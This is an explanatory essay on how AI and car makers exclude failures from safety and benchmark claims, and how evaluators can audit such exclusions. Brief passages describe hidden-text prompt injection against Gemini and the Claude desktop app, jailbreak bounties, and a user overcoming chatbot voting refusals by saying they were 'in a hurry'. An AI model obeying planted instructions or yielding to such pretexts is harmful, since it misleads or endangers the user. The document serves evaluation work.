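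Product liability law takes a similar approach. Under California's standard jury instructions, to escape liability completely on grounds of misuse, the maker has to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury may still assign the user some of the fault and reduce the damages.

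By this standard, OpenAI's argument about its usage policies makes it harder to argue that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that bans a use by name has foreseen it. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw the general problem but not a user who repeatedly talked his way past the warnings, or that the ban was itself a warning. The first reply seems weak if an innocent-sounding excuse was enough to get past them. The second is better, but a warning in the terms of service does little for a 16-year-old who hasn't read them.

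OpenAI makes a different argument about foreseeability in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. This argument is about one person's plans, and it may be right, depending on what he typed. An evaluator of a general safety claim can ask the easier question of whether some users will predictably ask for help with violence, which a company can foresee without being able to identify them.

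The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, so the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service should matter less there. Courts have to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and mentions lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. Companies can't limit this liability by contract, so the disclaimers common in AI companies' terms of service wouldn't protect them from it.

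The legal rules divide responsibility, which an evaluator doesn't need to do. If a jury finds a user 30% at fault, it may reduce the damages by 30%, but the evaluator should still count one full failure and record the user's part in it separately.

### What a bug bounty covers

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find security flaws in the companies' products and report them privately. The rules usually list the products researchers may test, the kinds of flaw that qualify, the methods researchers may not use, and the legal protection they get if they comply. Researchers earn nothing for reporting a flaw outside the rules, and they may lose the legal protection if they test outside them.

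Companies have good reasons to limit programmes that pay for reports of flaws. Staff have to check every report, and they couldn't read them all if a programme paid for anything odd a chatbot wrote. Some testing methods, such as tricking employees or overloading a server, are themselves harmful. Limits also direct researchers towards flaws the company can fix.

OpenAI's bug bounty, which began in 2023, excluded problems with the content of a model's answers, including jailbreaks. The company explained that such problems aren't separate bugs that can be fixed directly, and that solving them often takes substantial research. When Google started a bounty for AI products in October 2025, it also excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, and asked people to report them through each product's feedback function. But it included some attacks by third parties, such as planted text that makes an assistant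 take a harmful action in the user's account or leak private data.

Both companies' exclusions are reasonable rules for a bounty, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a threat model for the whole product. The statement "our bug bounty has found no serious flaws" covers only the flaws that the bounty pays for. Under OpenAI's original rules, that statement could have been true even if a researcher had found many ways to make ChatGPT give dangerous advice.

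A company can cover an excluded problem in a separate programme. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person in a vetted group to find a single jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions on biological and chemical risks. The standard was deliberately high, so someone whose method worked on only eight questions could not win the full prize, even though eight dangerous answers might be enough for a real attacker.

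In March 2026, OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems. The program accepts planted-text attacks on OpenAI's agents only if they work at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating one-off successes. But it also excludes an attack that works 40% of the time, and an attacker who sent that to 1,000 users could expect to succeed against about 400 of them.

An evaluator who wants to use a bounty as evidence should therefore ask for the following:

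- the scope rules on the dates when the testing took place;
- the number of reports that the company received, accepted and closed, with the reason for each closure;
- how many closed reports describe harm to an ordinary user;
- any private programmes, and whether their participants may publish what they find.

The closed reports are often more useful than the accepted ones, which the company has probably fixed.

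### Two reports that vendors closed

In September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that hidden text in an email or calendar entry could influence its Gemini assistant. A person wouldn't see the text, but Gemini would read it. Google closed the report. It didn't consider the problem a security bug, because an attacker could exploit it only by deceiving a person (social engineering).

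This argument has some merit. If the only result is a misleading summary, the user still has to believe it and act on it. A stranger can also mislead people with an ordinary email, and Google can't promise to prevent every such email.

But users have some defence against an ordinary email because they can read it and judge the sender. Here they would see only the assistant's version, which they have more reason to trust. FireTail also reported that the method failed against ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, so a defence was evidently possible. A claim that Gemini summarises email reliably shouldn't exclude this case, even if Google's decision not to treat it as a security bug was defensible.

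In February 2026, Anthropic closed a report of a more serious problem. LayerX, another security company, had found that if a user had installed certain extensions, text planted by an outsider could lead Anthropic's Claude desktop app to run harmful commands on the user's computer. Anthropic declined to fix this and told LayerX that the problem fell outside its current threat model, because users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them.

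This is a better reason than it may sound. Extensions that can run programs are useful because they are powerful, and a company can't protect people from every combination of tools they install. A professional programmer who installs such an extension probably understands the risk.

The reason is much weaker for everybody else. Anthropic introduced these extensions in 2025 as one-click installs, which suggests it wanted users without technical skills. Few of them would realize that a harmless extension that reads a calendar could become dangerous when combined with another one. They agreed to install the extensions, but not to let a stranger give the app instructions. The exclusion might be fair in a claim about expert users who have reviewed their permissions, but not in a claim that the app is safe for the public.

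In both cases the vendor held the user responsible, although a third party carried out the attack. An evaluator should look for this pattern in closed reports. It also helps to check whether the vendor's public claims mention the exclusion, since the public usually learns of a closed report only if the researcher publishes it.

### Auditing the exclusion

To find out whom an exclusion covers, the evaluator collects the failures that the maker has set aside as misuse and asks two reviewers to sort them into the four groups, with a fifth for unclear cases. The reviewers should read full conversations, since a single message can make a confused person look like an attacker. Suppose a maker has excluded 200 failures, and the reviewers attribute 20 to skilled attackers, 50 to people who broke the terms, 90 to ordinary users and 25 to planted text, and can't classify the other 15. The maker then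 can't describe this as an exclusion for attackers, because skilled attackers account for only a tenth of the failures.

Some cases belong to two groups. For example, a teenager who lies about their age has broken the terms but may also be an ordinary user in distress. Reviewers should record both groups for such a case, and the evaluator should apply the stricter test. Otherwise, a maker could exclude almost any vulnerable user by finding a term they broke.

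**Testing an exclusion includes estimating how many people it leaves out.** OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share stayed the same, that is about 1.35 million people a week. A guarantee that excluded self-harm would still cover 99.85% of users, but if ChatGPT responded badly to 1 in 100 of the excluded users, it would fail about 13,500 people a week.

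Skilled attackers are harder to count because the successful ones try not to be noticed, so the number of attempts a company detects is a minimum. For planted text, the number of attackers matters less than the share of tasks in which the system reads something an outsider could have written, since one person can send the same text to thousands of inboxes. For an email assistant, that share may be nearly all tasks.

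Testers who try to break a system reveal little about how it responds to people who only want help. The evaluator also needs good-faith testers who use the product for its advertised purpose and, like ordinary people, make mistakes, leave things out and get upset. For sensitive subjects, clinicians can write realistic simulated conversations so that nobody in a crisis has to take part.

Some test conversations should be long. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on, a problem that a test made up of single questions would miss. In February 2026, it said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

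The testers should also vary how hard they try to get round a refusal, from not trying at all, to rephrasing the question, to giving an innocent excuse, to using a published jailbreak. If the system fails when they don't try at all, "misuse" is the wrong explanation. If it fails only against the published jailbreak, an exclusion for deliberate circumvention may be fair in a claim about normal use. Whether an innocent excuse counts as misuse is disputed, because many people who give a reason for a question are telling the truth, so the evaluator should report those results separately.

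An evaluator can check whether a product is sold for a use that its terms forbid by comparing the terms with the advertisements, the app store description, the suggested questions on the opening screen and the company's statements about safety. For example, a maker that forbids medical use but suggests "Ask me about your symptoms" is encouraging people to use the product for medical questions.

In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI relied on its ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. In a public statement the same day, it said that it has safeguards to help people, "especially teens", when conversations turn sensitive. The two positions are compatible, since a company can forbid something and also prepare for people who do it anyway. But the public statement is a guarantee about teenagers in distress, so OpenAI can't exclude those teenagers when someone measures whether the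 safeguards work, even if the ban turns out to help it in court.

A product's design can also make a forbidden use more likely. In their petition to coordinate the cases, other families suing OpenAI allege that it built ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence, through features such as lasting memory of personal details and human-like displays of empathy. An evaluator can test the effects of these features without waiting for a court to rule, by running the same simulated conversations with the memory on and off, and with a warmer and a more neutral style. The comparison can show whether either feature makes users more likely to confide in the chatbot or makes its safeguards more likely to fail. If so, the maker's design has helped to produce the cases that the maker wants to exclude.

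## Detecting cases removed after the result was known

A maker that classifies a failed conversation as misuse has usually seen the failure first. Similarly, a benchmark team may discard a bad question after a model got it wrong, or a carmaker may revise its old crash figures. Such post hoc exclusions can bias the overall result even if every removal is justified, because people mostly look for reasons to remove a case when they dislike its outcome.

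### A one-sided review

Suppose a model answers 770 of 1,000 questions correctly, a score of 77%. Its developer asks reviewers to inspect the 230 failures. They find 40 questions with a faulty answer key and 60 that are ambiguous, and discard all 100. The score rises to 85.6% (770 of 900) without any change to the model.

The 40 faulty questions probably deserved removal. A model that knows the subject will usually disagree with a wrong answer key, so these questions are concentrated among the failures. Ambiguous questions are spread more evenly, because when a question has two defensible answers and the key accepts one, a good model might pick the accepted one about half the time. The failures included 60 ambiguous questions, so there were probably about 60 more among the successes, which nobody inspected. Discarding those as well leaves 710 right out of 840, or 84.5%.

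On these assumptions, the one-sided review inflated the score by only about one point, and the rest of the rise was a fair correction. But this depends on the reviewers being right about all 100 questions. When reviewers read only the failures, even their random mistakes raise the score. Suppose a test has no bad questions, but reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of the questions they read. If they read only the failures, they discard 23 of them and the score rises from 77% to 78.8%. The score would stay at 77% if they read everything, because they would also discard 77 successes.

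The mistakes probably won't be random either. A reviewer who sees that a strong model chose B when the answer key lists C will look for a reading that makes B correct, and with enough effort will find one for many questions.

Discarding questions after seeing the results can distort a comparison between models more than it distorts the score itself. Suppose a rival model answered 760 of the original questions correctly, including 50 of the 100 that the reviewers discarded. It then has 710 of the remaining 900 right, or 78.9%, so the first model's lead grows from 1 point to 6.7. The rival's failures may include just as many ambiguous questions, but nobody looked for them. An evaluator should therefore ask which model's failures prompted the review.

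### How long before a crash the system still counts

In driving data, a rule the company wrote long before a crash can still remove that crash automatically. The usual example is a limit on how long after a handover to the driver a crash still counts. Danger often causes the handover, so if a rule counted only crashes with the system on at impact, the danger that led to a crash would also tend to get it excluded.

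In June 2022, federal investigators reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Tesla had already said in its 2020 impact report that it counted any crash in which Autopilot had been on within the previous five seconds, so the finding doesn't support the claim, made by some people, that Tesla switched the system off to keep crashes out of its statistics. But a rule that counted only crashes with Autopilot on at the moment of impact could leave out many like these.

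Tesla now uses the same five-second window for FSD (Supervised), its more capable system, which still needs an attentive driver. A press report, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, quotes Tesla's explanation that the window captures crashes in which the driver disengaged the system, or the system aborted, shortly before impact. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman reports that Tesla also says the window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over. He approves of Tesla counting crashes regardless of blame, but thinks its comparison with other vehicles overstates the benefit.

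NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged, or an attempt to switch it on failed, at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. This federal window is six times as long as the five-second one. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 m in five seconds and 900 m in thirty.

Suppose that in 100 crashes the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. In 60 of them it was still on at impact, in 30 it had been off for less than 5 seconds, and in 10 it had been off for longer. A rule based on the moment of impact would count 60 crashes, Tesla's rule would count 90, and the federal rule would count all 100.

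Either window can be reasonable, depending on its purpose. Within 30 seconds, a driver may have switched the system off, left the motorway and carelessly hit a parked car. That crash would count against the system in a crash rate based on the 30-second window. NHTSA can tolerate some irrelevant crashes because it uses the reports to decide what to investigate. Five seconds may be too short if a driver takes over in a bad position and loses control more than five seconds later.

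The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to adopt five seconds, as in a UN regulation on driver assistance. NHTSA refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. The agency wanted to allow for the handover and for "mode confusion", in which a driver isn't sure who is driving. It also said that a significant change could make new reports hard to compare with old ones, though it invited more data.

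This argument would matter much less if a company published its crashes grouped by time since disengagement, for example under 1, 1–5, 5–10 and 10–30 seconds. Readers could then apply whichever window they thought was fair.

### The federal reporting thresholds

The amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. It treats Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, which need constant attention from a driver, differently from automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). A crash within the 30-second window now leads to the following:

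| Most serious consequence | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Damage up to $1,000, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly report |
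| Damage up to $1,000 in any other crash, such as another vehicle hitting the automated car | No report | No report |

Before the amendment, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor the damage. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes NHTSA's chief counsel as saying the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety". In its 2026 notice, NHTSA said that reports of minor damage were less likely to give it something to act on, and that it had wanted to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. It estimated that the paperwork would take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

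In AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), state officials objected to the new damage threshold, arguing that an automated car may have a defect even if the other driver caused the collision, and that a pattern of minor failures can be an early sign of a serious one. This is a good objection. For example, if a robotaxi brakes for no reason, the car behind may hit it only lightly, but a hundred such collisions would be worth knowing about.

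However, AAMVA overstated how much the amendment removes. It said the rule requires a monthly report only if the damage exceeds $1,000 *and* the automated car was the striking or only vehicle. Either condition is enough under the order, so a crash in which a robotaxi scrapes a bollard must still be reported, even if the damage is minor. In reply to the objections, NHTSA accepted that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but said it would still learn of the more severe cases and could learn of others from complaints and the press.

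The May 2026 notice left the thresholds unchanged. NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the 2025 rules for another three years, and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had wanted NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports and drop all crashes below $1,000. The Alliance complained that the data can't support comparisons because they don't include the number of vehicles or miles travelled. NHTSA agreed that it hadn't designed the reports for comparisons, but kept the Level 2 reports because they had informed many investigations.

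A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the cars got safer. NHTSA archives the data from earlier versions separately and has also changed how its charts sort crashes by type of system. Before looking for a trend across the two periods, an evaluator should apply the new thresholds to the old reports, as far as the old forms allow.

Some crashes never get into the data. Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out that a manufacturer has to report only crashes it has received notice of. Ford collected data from cars with its BlueCruise system for its own evaluations, but had not designed the system for collecting it to send information about crashes. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to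 identify crashes wherever they are technically able to. NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. That is true, but a company that collects less crash data may still report fewer crashes.

Redactions can also prevent an outside evaluator from telling whether a crash was a covered case. AAMVA asked for a field showing whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and NHTSA answered that the form already has one. But companies may claim that the contents of that field are confidential, along with the software version and parts of the crash description.

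### Revising figures that are already public

In January 2023, Tesla revised the crash rates in its past safety reports. It explained in footnotes that it had found, among other problems, events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed and events it had counted more than once. Both are good reasons to correct the rates.

*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* uses archived copies of Tesla's pages to compare the old and new figures for late 2018 to the end of 2021. The crash rate with Autopilot fell by only 3.6% on average. The comparison rate, for driving without Autopilot, changed to roughly Tesla's old rate for cars driven without active safety features. But about 93% of drivers keep front crash prevention switched on, and Tesla's automatic emergency braking turns itself on at every start, so the new comparison rate looks too high, which makes Autopilot look better.

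There may be an innocent explanation, such as mistakes in the old categories. A list of the removed and reclassified events would probably show whether that is the case. Without that list, outsiders can do little to check, because Tesla's reports are the only national source of crash rates for Level 2 systems.

### Publishing only the best version

A developer can also leave out whole tests. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 2 million of these contests, found that some companies could test many versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate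 leaderboard for images, and Google tested 10.

The best of several scores is biased upwards because each score is partly luck. In one test of this, two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is quite normal. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

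The margin of error also gives a rough estimate of how much luck alone could add. A 95% margin of 21 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *N* equally good versions will on average score above their true level by:

| Versions tested | Expected bonus in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
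| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

Larger gains require versions that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this case, but their figures for the gain conflict. In a summary, they report that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but in the main text they report that testing 20 adds about 50. The direction of the effect isn't in doubt, but neither number is safe to quote as the size of Meta's advantage.

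LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the study when it came out. It said it invited every developer to submit more models, so one company's decision to test more often wasn't unfair to the others. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use, and that the simulation was flawed because it treated real differences between models as luck.

LMArena has a point that if a company builds 27 versions and releases the one people like best, much of the higher score is a real improvement, at least in the eyes of Arena's voters. But this holds only if the company releases the version it tested, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee of that. LMArena could also have published the number of private versions and their scores without naming them. It could remove the part of the score that comes from luck by discarding the votes a company used to choose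 its version and scoring that version on new ones.

The study also found that the organisers had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. (Some models must be in both counts, since they add up to more than 243.) Of the 205, 64% were open models, which anyone could download. Removing models affects the scores of the remaining ones, because the Bradley–Terry method needs enough contests linking all the models, directly or through others.

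Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena showed its model to voters too rarely. Their main recommendations, which would also apply to Cohere, are a ban on withdrawing scores, a public limit on private versions (perhaps three at a time) and a full list of removed models.

### Settling a dispute with a rerun

McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by the broadcaster NPR just before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and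 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The argument is plausible, because Claude's website gives the model default instructions that other developers' apps may lack, but Anthropic raised this exclusion after seeing the result. An evaluator can test the claim without guessing at the company's motives. If the missing safeguards caused the errors, the same questions should produce fewer errors on the website.

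The testers said they had made this comparison internally and found the answers similar. That is evidence against Anthropic's explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the summary of NPR's story doesn't give the number of questions or the error rates on each interface.

A rerun that both sides could accept would take little work. Testers would put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day, remove anything that reveals which interface gave each answer, and have the answers graded against official election rules. About 85 questions on each interface would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 33% to 15%. The testers should publish all the answers. They should also act quickly, because Anthropic said it had recently updated the website's default instructions for requests for voting advice, and a test of the new version might not settle a dispute about the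 old one.

Even if the website did much better, the October result would still be evidence about apps that other companies build on Claude without adding safeguards. The exclusion would then be fair in a claim about Claude's website but not in one about Claude in general.

Repeating an experiment can't settle every dispute of this kind. NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, posing as three different voters. All five refused at first, but four produced lists of candidates for the liberal and conservative voters after two or three prompts. Saying the user was "in a hurry" overcame most of the refusals. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Repeating the experiment would show how reliably the trick works, but only usage data can show how often real voters do something similar, which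 is what OpenAI disputes.

Anthropic's spokesperson said that requests for a recommendation on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in late September, but that was a quiet period. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at over 5% on Election Day. If requests for a recommendation grew in proportion, they reached about 0.1% of conversations. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding about judges and ballot measures than about prominent contests. An evaluator should weight excluded cases by how common they are when the guarantee matters most.

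### Four checks

1. **A dated protocol.** Before anyone runs the system, the developer writes down which cases it may remove, who decides, how many versions it will test and, for driving data, the counting window. It lodges a copy with an outsider to prove the date. The rules have to work without the results. For example, a question might count as ambiguous if at least two of five experts disagree with the key.
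2. **A log of every removal**, including whole test runs and tasks omitted for technical reasons.
3. **Reviewers who don't know the result.** They see the question and the key but not the model's answer. For driving, they could watch recordings that stop at the handover, with some that ended in a crash and some that ended safely.
4. **Equal scrutiny of successes.** Reviewers read the successes too, or a random sample of them, mixed in with the failures and judged by the same rules.

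A removal log needs only a few columns. For the test with 1,000 questions, part of it might look like this:

| Question | Result known | Removed | Reason | Original result | Reviewer knew the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 214 | 3 March | 5 March | Faulty key | Failure | Yes |
| 387 | 3 March | 5 March | Ambiguous | Failure | Yes |
| 641 | 3 March | 19 March | Ambiguous | Success | No |

The evaluator first counts the failures among the removed questions. If removal had nothing to do with the result, about 23 of the 100 would be failures, but in the one-sided review all 100 were. Some excess is normal because of the faulty keys, so the evaluator can't prove bias from the log alone. To measure the bias, the evaluator has new reviewers judge the 230 failures and 230 randomly chosen successes without telling them which are which. If the reviewers confirm the original 100 removals and also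 reject 18 of the successes, the same review would reject about 60 of all 770 successes, and the corrected score would be about 84.5%.

When a developer keeps no log, an evaluator may still be able to tell that it removed something. If a test has 1,000 equally weighted questions, every score is a multiple of 0.1%, so a score of 85.56% can't be based on all of them. Archived web pages can show old figures, as they did for Tesla. The evaluator can also ask the organisation that runs the test how many versions the developer submitted.

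No protocol can anticipate every problem. If a power cut ruins 12 test runs and the protocol has no rule about power cuts, the developer should still remove them, mark the removal in the log as outside the protocol, and rerun all 12, including any that the model had already passed.

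## Recalculating the result with excluded cases put back

If a developer has logged the result of every case it removed, an evaluator can add those results back to the total. Often the results are unavailable, because the developer never ran the system on the excluded cases or never published what happened. The evaluator can still work out the best and worst possible overall results.

### The worst and best cases

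Let *c* be the coverage and *a* the accuracy on covered cases. The worst-case bound counts every excluded case as a failure, and the best-case bound counts every one as a success:

worst case = *c* × *a*

best case = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*)

Suppose a system is 99% accurate on the 80% of cases it covers. Its correct answers on those cases make up 0.8 × 99%, or 79.2%, of all cases. The excluded cases could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so the overall accuracy is between 79.2% and 99.2%.

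The range of possible overall accuracy is always as wide as the excluded share. If 20% of cases are excluded, raising the covered accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises both ends by 0.7 points, but the range is still 20 points wide. The bounds are therefore especially loose for claims of very high reliability. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses under conditions that hold 98% of the time, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 201 in 10,000.

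A range that wide seldom settles anything by itself. It is often more useful to ask how well the system would have to do on the excluded cases for the overall result to be good enough. This is the tipping point. If *t* is the overall accuracy that a buyer needs:

tipping point = (*t* − *c* × *a*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

For the system above and a target of 95%, this is (0.95 − 0.792) ÷ 0.2, so at least 79% of the excluded cases must be right. Other targets give:

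| Overall accuracy needed | Share of excluded cases that must be right |
|---|---|
| 75% | None, since the covered cases are enough |
| 90% | 54% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 99.5% | Impossible |

People who know the excluded cases can usually judge whether the tipping point is plausible. If a clinic's own specialists can interpret only half the photographs its software excludes, the clinic shouldn't expect the software to get 79% of them right.

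### OpenAI's 23 missing tasks

A coding test from 2025 shows how a small exclusion can decide a ranking. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened the original tasks for quality.

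OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) called GPT-5 "state-of-the-art" and reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A footnote says OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they could not run on its systems. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, scored 74.5%, according to *Claude Opus 4.1 boosts AI coding and research with 64K context* (Buntz, 2025). Leaving tasks out was fairly common at the time. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's description of its own test runs, reports that Epoch dropped 16 tasks and that Anthropic had used only 489 for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's later releases used all 500.

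Putting the 23 tasks back gives these ranges:

| Model | Published score | Tasks counted | Possible score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 477 | 52.1% to 56.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 477 | 65.9% to 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | 71.5% to 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 500 | 74.5% |

Claude Opus 4.1's score falls inside GPT-5's range, so we can't tell from the figures published that August which model scored higher. GPT-5 needed to solve about 15 of the 23 missing tasks, or 66%, to match Opus 4.1. It had solved 75% of the other tasks, so it would have fallen behind if the missing ones were even moderately harder. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 improved on the company's o3 model was much better supported, because those two models' ranges don't overlap.

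In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* had already reported that GPT-4.1's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as 0. The GPT-5 announcement gave no such figure, although it would have been more useful there because GPT-5 had a close rival. OpenAI listed the same 23 tasks by name both times, so it is very unlikely to have chosen them to suit GPT-5.

In September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that the company had fixed the problem and now reported on all 500 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%, behind Opus 4.1. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved only about 7 of the 23 restored tasks. This estimate is rough because scores vary between runs and OpenAI may have changed the prompt or other settings.

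The bounds correct only for missing tasks, not for differences in setup, which can easily be larger than the 0.4 points that separated the two models in August. GPT-5 performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and worse than Claude Opus 4 when the SWE-bench team (2025) ran it with a simple set of tools and medium reasoning effort.

### What became of the benchmark

Few people would now use SWE-bench Verified to compare leading models, and OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they expected a function name that the description never mentioned. All the leading models OpenAI checked could also reproduce details of some tasks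 or their published solutions, so this material had been in their training data.

The testing firm Vals AI has archived its *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark because scores are close to the maximum. As of 1 September 2026, the highest score in its table is 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5. That model failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Better guesses about what the tests expect may explain some of these passes, but memory of the published solutions probably explains some too.

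OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An evaluator can also use bounds to take bad cases out. The best score that OpenAI mentions, 80.3%, means 587 tasks solved and 144 failed. Some of the solved tasks may be broken, because some broken tasks have tests that miss incomplete solutions. Suppose that 200 tasks are broken, the lower of OpenAI's two counts, and that nobody has published which of them the model passed. Its score on the 531 sound tasks is then between 72.9% (387 solved), if it passed all 200 broken tasks, and 100%, if all its failures were on broken tasks.

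The benchmark's organisers could replace that range with a single number. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

### Counting unreadable scans

Medical researchers have a standard version of the worst case, called the intention-to-diagnose approach. A study of a diagnostic test normally sorts patients into a table with two rows (test positive or negative) and two columns (disease present or absent). An unreadable scan fits neither row, so researchers often drop it. The intention-to-diagnose approach adds a third row for these scans and counts each one as an error. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a 2019 meta-analysis, defines an unreadable scan under this approach as a false negative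 if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not.

In the thesis *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, Schütz (2013) measured how much putting excluded cases back changes the results for CT scans of the heart's arteries. The thesis is based on a 2012 paper Schütz wrote with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. They found 120 suitable studies, but only 26, with 2,298 patients, allowed them to calculate the results with and without the excluded cases.

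| Measure | Unreadable scans left out | Unreadable scans counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The share of diseased patients whom the scan missed rose about fourfold, from 1.8% to 7.3%. The positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a positive result is among people with the disease than among people without it, fell by half.

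Which column to use depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to offer the scan to everyone with chest pain should use the second column, because some of those patients will get no usable result. A patient who already has a clear positive scan should use a figure closer to 9.1, because other people's unreadable scans don't make that result less reliable.

A conclusion is much more convincing if it holds in the worst case. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that CT still outperformed two other heart tests after the conservative count lowered CT's figures. Most of the unreadable scans came from studies with older machines, so the reduction may be smaller today.

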